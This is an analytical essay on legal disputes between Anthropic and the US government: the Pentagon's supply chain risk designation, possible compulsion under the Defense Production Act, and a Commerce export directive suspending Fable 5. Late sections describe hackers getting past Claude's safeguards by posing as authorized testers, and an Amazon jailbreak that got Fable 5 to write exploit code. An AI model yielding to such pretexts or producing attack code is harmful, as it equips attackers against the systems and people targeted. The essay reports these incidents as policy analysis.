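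Suppose an honest American company sells navigation software for drones and openly programs it never to route them over hospitals. Lin and Henderson would not call this company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon could buy something else. On the majority's reading, the definition fits because the company has manipulated the software's design to deny a function. The definition would also fit if the Pentagon had asked for the feature, although no secretary would then find it necessary to exclude the software. Exclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the secretary likes the restriction, which is what worried Henderson.

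The Pentagon might have good reason to keep this software out of its drones, including those that contractors build. It could do so by requiring that any drone it buys go wherever the operator sends it. That would have the same effect on the drones as excluding the company as a supply chain risk, without telling its other customers that the company is a security threat.

If the company instead writes its rule about hospitals only into the contract, even the majority should have trouble finding manipulation, because a contract clause doesn't change how the software works. Claude Gov's usage policy was a limit of this kind, but the majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and on what it might train into later versions.

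The hardest case is a company whose model behaves differently with each new version, even though nobody there intends it. One release of a translation model might handle Persian slang well and the next might get it wrong. The judges in the majority worried about this at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

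Unpredictability alone shouldn't meet either definition, though. Both require that someone interfere with a product "so as to" affect how it works, and nobody causes a training accident for that purpose. The majority did not require a bad motive, but the restrictions it described were deliberate. If accidents counted, officials could designate every frontier developer as a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon can guard against accidental changes by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the new one passes, since, as Lin noted, it decides when to deploy each new Claude model. Tests protect less well against a developer that deliberately hides a behavior, because the developer can choose one that testers are unlikely to look for. The Pentagon therefore needs some power to exclude a supplier on suspicion, but the suspicion should rest on more than a contract dispute.

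The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the definition of a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Many ordinary products have limits that their makers chose. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can't tell from the statute which of these limits might lead to a designation, since that depends on what a future secretary objects to.

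### Alternatives and advance notice

The courts also disagreed about how carefully the Pentagon had considered milder measures. Lin found only boilerplate statements that no such measures were available. Hegseth had sent six congressional committees identical letters, without the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office this responsibility. Lin replied that nobody had changed the regulation.

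That rule has a practical purpose. Michael was assessing how dangerous Anthropic was while trying to get it to accept a contract term, and a finding of danger would punish the company for refusing. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have reached the same conclusion, but that official's finding would have been more credible.

The D.C. Circuit majority required much less. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. Such an inquiry could take months, and the Pentagon was at war. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude and written its requirements into new contracts without such an inquiry.

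The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin answered that existing rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies that the government has debarred, or formally excluded from federal contracts. This answer is incomplete because the rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude.

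Lin held that due process gave Anthropic a right to be heard before the government both damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. The government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step. It also did not need to protect secrets, since it later filed the whole record publicly. Michael's memorandum rested largely on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. With advance notice, the company could have corrected that belief before Hegseth decided.

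The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could wait to hear from Anthropic until after making its determination, because it needed to act quickly. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the formal determination, dated March 3, only on March 19. It then responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority treated any earlier failure to give notice as harmless because Anthropic had by then made its case and been refused.

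This reasoning is rather weak. Hegseth had publicly declared on February 27 that his decision was final, and by June his lawyers had spent months defending it, so he was probably less open to persuasion than before the announcement. Lin relied on an August decision about a firm that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", in which the D.C. Circuit itself had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

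The timetable also casts doubt on the claim of urgency. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and kept using it during a war. It may have urgently needed to stop new projects from depending on Claude, even if it couldn't replace Claude in existing ones at once, but it could have done so by pausing new purchases while Anthropic prepared its answer.

### Whether the government punished speech

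The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says on matters of public concern. To win, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures and that they would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had said nothing.

Lin ruled for Anthropic, relying partly on the timing. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute had reached the news, and the measures came the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk was rising. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had treated them as a security problem.

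The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, and that the measures came only after he rejected the term. This is a serious argument, but the government's lawyers weakened it by writing in another filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that accepting the term would not have protected the company from the measures.

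The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In April, when the panel declined to suspend the designation, it had similarly called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

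The two courts considered partly different speech by Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered whether the Pentagon had acted because the company supports more regulation of AI, and there is little evidence that it did. Lin considered the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position, and Michael's memorandum mentions that criticism repeatedly.

Both courts may be right about the measures they examined. The Pentagon would probably have stopped using Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to the press, since it couldn't get the terms it wanted. But a disagreement over contract terms doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military caterer couldn't buy it. Neither measure helped commanders get a model that would do more of what they asked, so a wish to punish Anthropic explains them better.

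Lin was also troubled by how far the government's argument could go. She asked its lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no. Thayer thinks she gave too little weight to the military's operational uncertainty, but agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### How both rulings can stand, and what happens next

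The rulings can stand together because the courts reviewed different government actions. Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and the ban on contractors' dealings, and she barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She could not review the designation under section 4713 because Congress reserved those cases for the D.C. Circuit. That court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A supplier might well "manipulate" its product without being an "adversary" who would "subvert" it.

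The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because both courts considered largely the same memorandum and the same week of events. A higher court could accept both results by holding that the Pentagon excluded Claude over a contract term, while the government blacklisted Anthropic everywhere else for its criticism.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may use it in their other business. Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had no authority to issue his order, because the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

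On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive.

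Lin's ruling took effect immediately because she refused to pause it for even seven days. In April, the government had appealed her preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final order of August.

Meanwhile, Huamani reported that the Pentagon can continue removing Claude. Some classified work still used Claude when the Pentagon's own deadline passed at the start of September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure than Michael's estimate of September 10. If the full court overturns the designation, contractors could again build Claude into military software where their contracts allow it.

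## Compelling a company to supply its model

American officials would most likely rely on the Defense Production Act to order a developer to supply its model. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic at the February 24 meeting, but the government excluded the company instead. Courts have therefore not had to decide whether the Act lets a president override a developer's usage policy or direct how the developer trains a model.

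Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to shift factories to military production. Its powers range from mild to very coercive, and officials have used the mild ones far more often.

### What the Act lets a president command

Under Title I of the Act, a president can compel a company to fill a defense order before any other order. Officials use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein calls it the Act's "workhorse".

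Title I also lets a president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it. It lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

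James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He described its broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". If he is right, the power's breadth is poor evidence that Congress considered everything the wording might allow.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), which is trivial for a frontier developer. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called the rule "overreach", and Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office. As a precedent,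 the rule still makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, although reporting on a model is a much milder duty than supplying it.

Title III mostly covers financial support, such as loans, subsidies and promises to buy, and much of the Act's recent use has been of this kind. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump also invoked the Act in October to raise oil production. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries.

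The definition of national defense covers a model on the Pentagon's classified networks without being stretched that far, so a lawsuit over an order to its developer would be about how much the government can demand. Three possible demands raise quite different legal problems.

### First place in the queue

The mildest order would require a developer to serve the government before its other customers. Running a model takes computing capacity, and when too many people use it at once, some have to wait. Under a priority order, a military headquarters would get its answers before a bank or a student.

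The government would rely on the part of Title I that lets a president require that defense orders "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". The company would have little basis to object, because it already sells the product and the order changes only who gets it first. Rozenshtein considers this authority well established, and nobody in the Anthropic dispute contested it.

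A priority order also wouldn't have helped Hegseth, whose complaint was never about delays. Such an order would be useful if a war suddenly increased the military's demand for computing power, and officials might then send it to the cloud provider rather than the developer. It might also speed up delivery of a new model that the company already sells, but the government would get the model on the company's usual terms, including the usage policy.

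### The same model without the usage policy

Hegseth most likely wanted to go one step further and have the existing Claude without the two contractual limits. Whether the Act allows this depends largely on whether Claude without the limits is the same product or a new one.

The government would argue that a model supplied under different usage terms is the same product, since its weights and abilities don't change. Claude Gov supports this argument, because its usage policy was purely contractual and Anthropic could have dropped it without changing the weights. The government could rely on the allocation power, which lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. A usage policy is a set of conditions, so the president would arguably only be replacing the company's conditions with his own.

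Anthropic would probably answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. It could also cite the Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, which lets a company reject an order from a buyer who can't or won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic's Pentagon policy had always contained the two limits, so they look like regularly established terms. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so one part of the administration could remove the company's protection at the request of another.

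A better argument for the company may be that "allocate" normally means dividing up something scarce. When the government sent copper to a shell factory in 1951, a civilian factory went without. Giving the military a copy of Claude takes nothing away from Anthropic's other customers, although running it might use computers they need. The Congressional Research Service writes that before using Title I, a president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. Hegseth would have struggled to show this after telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The government could reply that this test concerns the distribution of materials to civilians and has little to do with the terms of one company's military contract.

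Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. That seems right for a model the Pentagon already has, because the order would do little more than suspend a contract clause. It is less clear for future versions, because a company required to deliver them without limits would also have to keep working for a customer it would rather refuse.

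### A retrained model

The most intrusive order would make the developer retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. This would change the product itself, like ordering a chemical company to make its solvent more explosive. If the company sold the solvent on the condition that nobody use it in weapons, an order to drop that condition would leave the chemical unchanged.

The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and the government could argue that retraining a model qualifies. It could also cite the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, which, according to Baker, already hold that the Act lets officials force a company to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make.

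Baker himself thinks the text doesn't go that far, and that if Congress had meant to give this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". By default, the regulation also lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Courts have grown reluctant to find vast powers in vague statutes, and a developer could argue that training a model is a form of protected speech.

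The company's case is much stronger here than it is for the usage policy, but Anthropic had already trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when users give it classified material. The government could therefore argue that adjusting refusals for military customers is a service Anthropic already provides. That argument would be fairly persuasive if officials wanted a model that doesn't refuse to work with intelligence reports, but far less so if they wanted one to run autonomous weapons, which Anthropic has never offered and says Claude can't do reliably.

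### Apple and the FBI

The closest precedent for an order to retrain a model comes from the FBI's attempts to make Apple help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to weaken the protections on a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. In a New York case, a magistrate judge denied the FBI's request, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

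These cases suggest that judges may hesitate to make a company work against its own product, even when officials have a clearly legitimate goal such as investigating a murder. In the San Bernardino case, Apple would also have had to assign engineers to build new software that it considered dangerous, much as Anthropic would have to assign researchers to remove safeguards it had trained into Claude.

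The legal comparison is weaker. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers but doesn't give anyone a right to compel production. The Defense Production Act gives the president that right, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Anthropic was also a military contractor, while Apple had only made a phone the FBI wanted to search.

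The FBI also had a stronger case for needing Apple than the Pentagon has for needing Anthropic, which favors Anthropic. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI at first believed that only Apple could help it get into the iPhone, because the phone accepts only software that Apple has approved. The Pentagon could buy another company's model. Even so, the San Bernardino case ended when the FBI found an alternative, which is a reason to doubt officials who say that only one company can help them.

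### Research under orders

Even if a court upheld an order to retrain a model, the government would need the company's researchers to do the work well. An order under the Act binds the company, but its employees can resign, and rival developers would be glad to hire them. Some researchers would probably object as strongly as Alex Turner did to Google's Pentagon deal.

Researchers who stay might do only what the order strictly requires. An inspector can weigh copper and test its purity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is as good as the company could have made it, because training involves many small decisions about data and experiments. A researcher who dislikes the project can stop suggesting improvements, and nobody could prove that she was holding any back.

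How much the government needs a company's goodwill depends on the task. It needs almost none to have its orders filled first, and very little to have a clause removed from a contract. A few willing engineers could probably also remove some refusals from a finished model, and plenty of people in the industry support the military's work. Compulsion is least suited to producing the next frontier model, which takes months of work by the company's best researchers. But Hegseth wanted the newest models, so he needed the company to keep doing good research.

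If a developer's researchers were reluctant to retrain its model, officials could try ordering the company to hand over the weights so that someone else could do it. That would avoid the problem for one model, but it would also take the company's most valuable asset, which comes close to nationalization. The government would then have to find its own people to train the successor.

### Essential and dangerous at once

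Rozenshtein, like Amodei, found it hard to reconcile Hegseth's threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply its model. Calling the company a risk fits poorly with an order that would treat its technology as essential to national defense.

The best reply is that both threats addressed the same danger, the company's control over how the military used Claude. A hospital that depends on a drug from an unreliable manufacturer might try to force the manufacturer to deliver or switch to another drug. Either would protect the hospital from the manufacturer's whims, so it makes sense to consider both before choosing. The drug can also be essential now but replaceable within a year. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out fits this reply fairly well, since officials kept using Claude while they looked for a substitute.

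The reply works only if the danger lay in the contract terms, which an order could have removed. In court, however, the government said it feared Anthropic would secretly tamper with future versions. If the government suspects a company of planning to corrupt its software, forcing that company to train the software is a bad idea, and the order would make the company resent the government even more. So the threat to compel Anthropic is evidence that in February Hegseth did not really expect sabotage.

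The two threats also required officials to make findings that weaken each other. Hegseth had to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available before he could designate Anthropic. An order under the Act would have required the government to explain why defense needed this particular company, which gets harder with every other supplier the government signs. Officials can change their minds, but a judge who reads both sets of papers will expect them to explain what changed in three days.

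### How a threat can work without an order

A threat to use the Act can change a company's behavior even if a court would probably strike down the order. Baker wrote that having potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". Much of the Act's influence over AI companies may therefore come from uncertainty about what it authorizes.

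The Act carries criminal penalties, so executives who defied an order would risk prosecution. Bullock expected that Anthropic would instead comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can halt a government action within days. Even then, the company would spend months in litigation without knowing whether it would have to keep supplying the model. Even if its lawyers think it has a two-in-three chance of winning, it may give in when conceding means giving up one contract clause and losing could put officials in charge of its training.

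A threat is also harder to challenge than an order. A judge has no written demand to examine, and the company can't be sure which of the three demands officials would make. A company that gives in signs what looks like an ordinary contract, so outsiders may never learn that the government used the Act.

The threat failed with Anthropic. Amodei refused publicly, and the government chose to exclude the company, which did not require defending a novel reading of the Act. The threat's effect on other developers is harder to judge, since those that signed agreements after it, such as OpenAI and Google, also had other reasons to want them. Later threats under the Act may also be less effective, now that one company has refused and no order followed.

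Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, objected to the threat the next day. Warren said that Congress's purpose in passing the Act was not to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The senators warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong Act.

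### Whether Congress renewed the Act

That consensus survived at least until September. Most of the Act's powers would have expired on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap spending law. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. These votes were mainly about keeping the government funded, so they don't show how many members would let a president compel an AI company to supply its model.

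The extension changed only the Act's expiry date (Congressional Record, 2026), so it changed nothing about AI. It also didn't restore Biden's reporting rule, which was part of his executive order rather than the Act. Most of the Act's powers will lapse after December 11 unless Congress renews them. They have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, although Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950.

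A longer renewal could make an order like the one Hegseth threatened somewhat harder to issue. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let a president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI among other fields. As of August 13, the bill had no companion in the Senate.

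The emergency requirement would rule out using Title I just to win a peacetime argument over contract terms. But a president can declare a national emergency himself, and he could have cited the war with Iran within days of the ultimatum. The bill's new condition also concerns when a president may give orders, so it doesn't address Baker's complaint about what he may order, in particular whether a company has to make something it doesn't sell.

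## The argument from sensitive technology

Technology is sensitive because of the harm an adversary or a criminal could do with it. It can be valuable, or useful to an army, without being sensitive. Soldiers need boots, but an enemy who buys American boots is hardly more dangerous. A model that halves the cost of designing cars is very valuable, but if a rival copies it, the owner loses money and nobody is injured. A recipe for a nerve agent is extremely sensitive even though it has almost no lawful buyers.

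Public debate often conflates the argument from sensitive technology with an economic one. An essay in Lawfare criticizes the assumption that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by denying its best models to rivals. That assumption would justify keeping even a harmless model at home. The argument from sensitivity covers only abilities that help someone do serious damage, and only to the extent that they can't get them elsewhere. For example, restricting a model that explains lock-picking won't stop burglars if a library book explains it just as well.

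### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some models give whoever can use them abilities that can do grave harm.
2. Developers cannot, or will not, keep those abilities from adversaries and criminals.
3. The state can.
4. Restricting the models costs less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore the state may decide who gets these models and when.

The clearest evidence that some models are dangerous comes from computer security. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Britain's AI Security Institute later had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt a 32-step attack that would take an expert about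 20 hours, using a test network. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded more often. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in summer 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. But making a weapon also takes materials and practice in a laboratory, which a model can't supply.

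Cody objects that there is no real difference between offensive and defensive use, since finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving vetted organizations access to Mythos, had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The ability is still dangerous, but restricting it also takes the tool away from defenders, which counts against a restriction.

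Developers probably can't keep such abilities from adversaries. The hackers in the 2025 campaign got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorized tests. Thieves could also steal the weights. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked the government to plan for such theft. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control altogether. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

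Developers may also be unwilling to hold models back, because a developer earns the revenue from a release but would bear only part of the damage from an attack. Anthropic first judged models of the Mythos class too dangerous to release. It then released one to the public in June 2026, just over a week after filing for a stock market listing, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic attributed the change to better safeguards, which may well be true, but outsiders can't easily verify it. OpenAI, however, did hold back Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first, limiting them to trusted testers.

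The state can compel a company and has intelligence that the company lacks, but it can only compel companies within its reach. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can track a machine by its serial number. That seems right for weights that have left the developer's servers, but a model that customers use over the internet does have a chokepoint, because the developer can switch it off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly thinks that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

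The value of a restriction depends on how much it lowers the chance of an attack as well as on how much damage the attack would do. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of an attack that would do $500 billion of damage by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $500 million of damage, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If attackers can get the same ability from another model, the restriction prevents almost no damage and isn't worth any serious cost. Restrictions can also backfire. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world toward Chinese models.

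### Nuclear secrets, patents and encryption

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret as soon as it existed, even if a physicist had worked it out privately and no official had classified it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Nuclear controls have lasted partly because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce without being noticed.

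Patent secrecy is much narrower. Since the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government has been able to withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication would endanger national security. An order covers one invention and lapses after a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation.

In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program, and other programmers challenged the controls in court. By 1996, the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the milder controls of the Commerce Department. According to Cody, it did so because officials had realized they couldn't contain published mathematics. He adds that the government made a similar mistake after 2013, when Commerce proposed a rule on "intrusion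 software" that would also have covered legitimate security testing. Commerce had to withdraw the rule.

AI models mostly resemble encryption, because companies abroad develop them independently. Secrecy from creation works best when the state has authority over nearly everyone who could make the discovery, and poorly when a laboratory in Beijing can reach the same result a few months later. An open-weight model is very like Zimmermann's program because anyone who has downloaded it can keep it, whereas users of a hosted model never get a copy. Training a frontier model also takes huge numbers of advanced chips, whose supply can be restricted somewhat like that of enriched uranium, though much less effectively. Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but argues that this success doesn't carry over to a file that someone can send in seconds.

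In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that created an export-control category for certain closed model weights but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so when officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no category for it.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

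Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

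Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then bypassed these safeguards using a technique known as a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it.

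The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since a company may well refuse to withdraw a new product on verbal evidence.

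On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters to impose a license requirement on one company, privately and with immediate effect, without first publishing a rule. It had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

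Lutnick's restriction applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not give access to a German student in Boston or to its own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped the student. An American in Berlin was not a foreign person, but giving that person access would have been an export to Germany. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

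Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex and their foreign staff, and to let its own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

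In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers note that his letter sets no criteria for this and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

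### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited in his letter. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

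Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the answers, or any use of the model. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Some answers might also fall under the regulations, which cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, including certain hacking tools. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

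The government's case is weakest on use of the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power. Users of Fable 5 see its replies but not its weights, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it.

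The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the replies. If enough replies amount to a copy, giving them to foreigners slowly exports the model. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule exempts object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far more practical. But distillation takes millions of exchanges, so it would justify limits on volume and checks on suspicious accounts. It's a poor reason to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

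The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with the regulation on military intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers think Commerce had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do, but they found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person in the world on that basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

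Four members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. A more orderly option, which Mayer Brown suggests, would be for Commerce to define the worrying abilities in technical terms and publish a control that applies to every developer.

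### Whether the directive was justified

The case for the directive is mainly about speed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so if its safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account would have one of the best hacking tools in existence. Anthropic itself wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who hears of a jailbreak on a Friday can't know by that evening whether it is narrow. Anthropic can turn the model back on if it is, so suspending it right away is safer than risking an attack that can't be undone.

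This argument reasonably defends a suspension of a few days, but it is a much weaker defense of one lasting 18 days. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout the suspension. If the danger was what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, the directive withheld a capability that foreign intelligence services could already get from a Chinese company.

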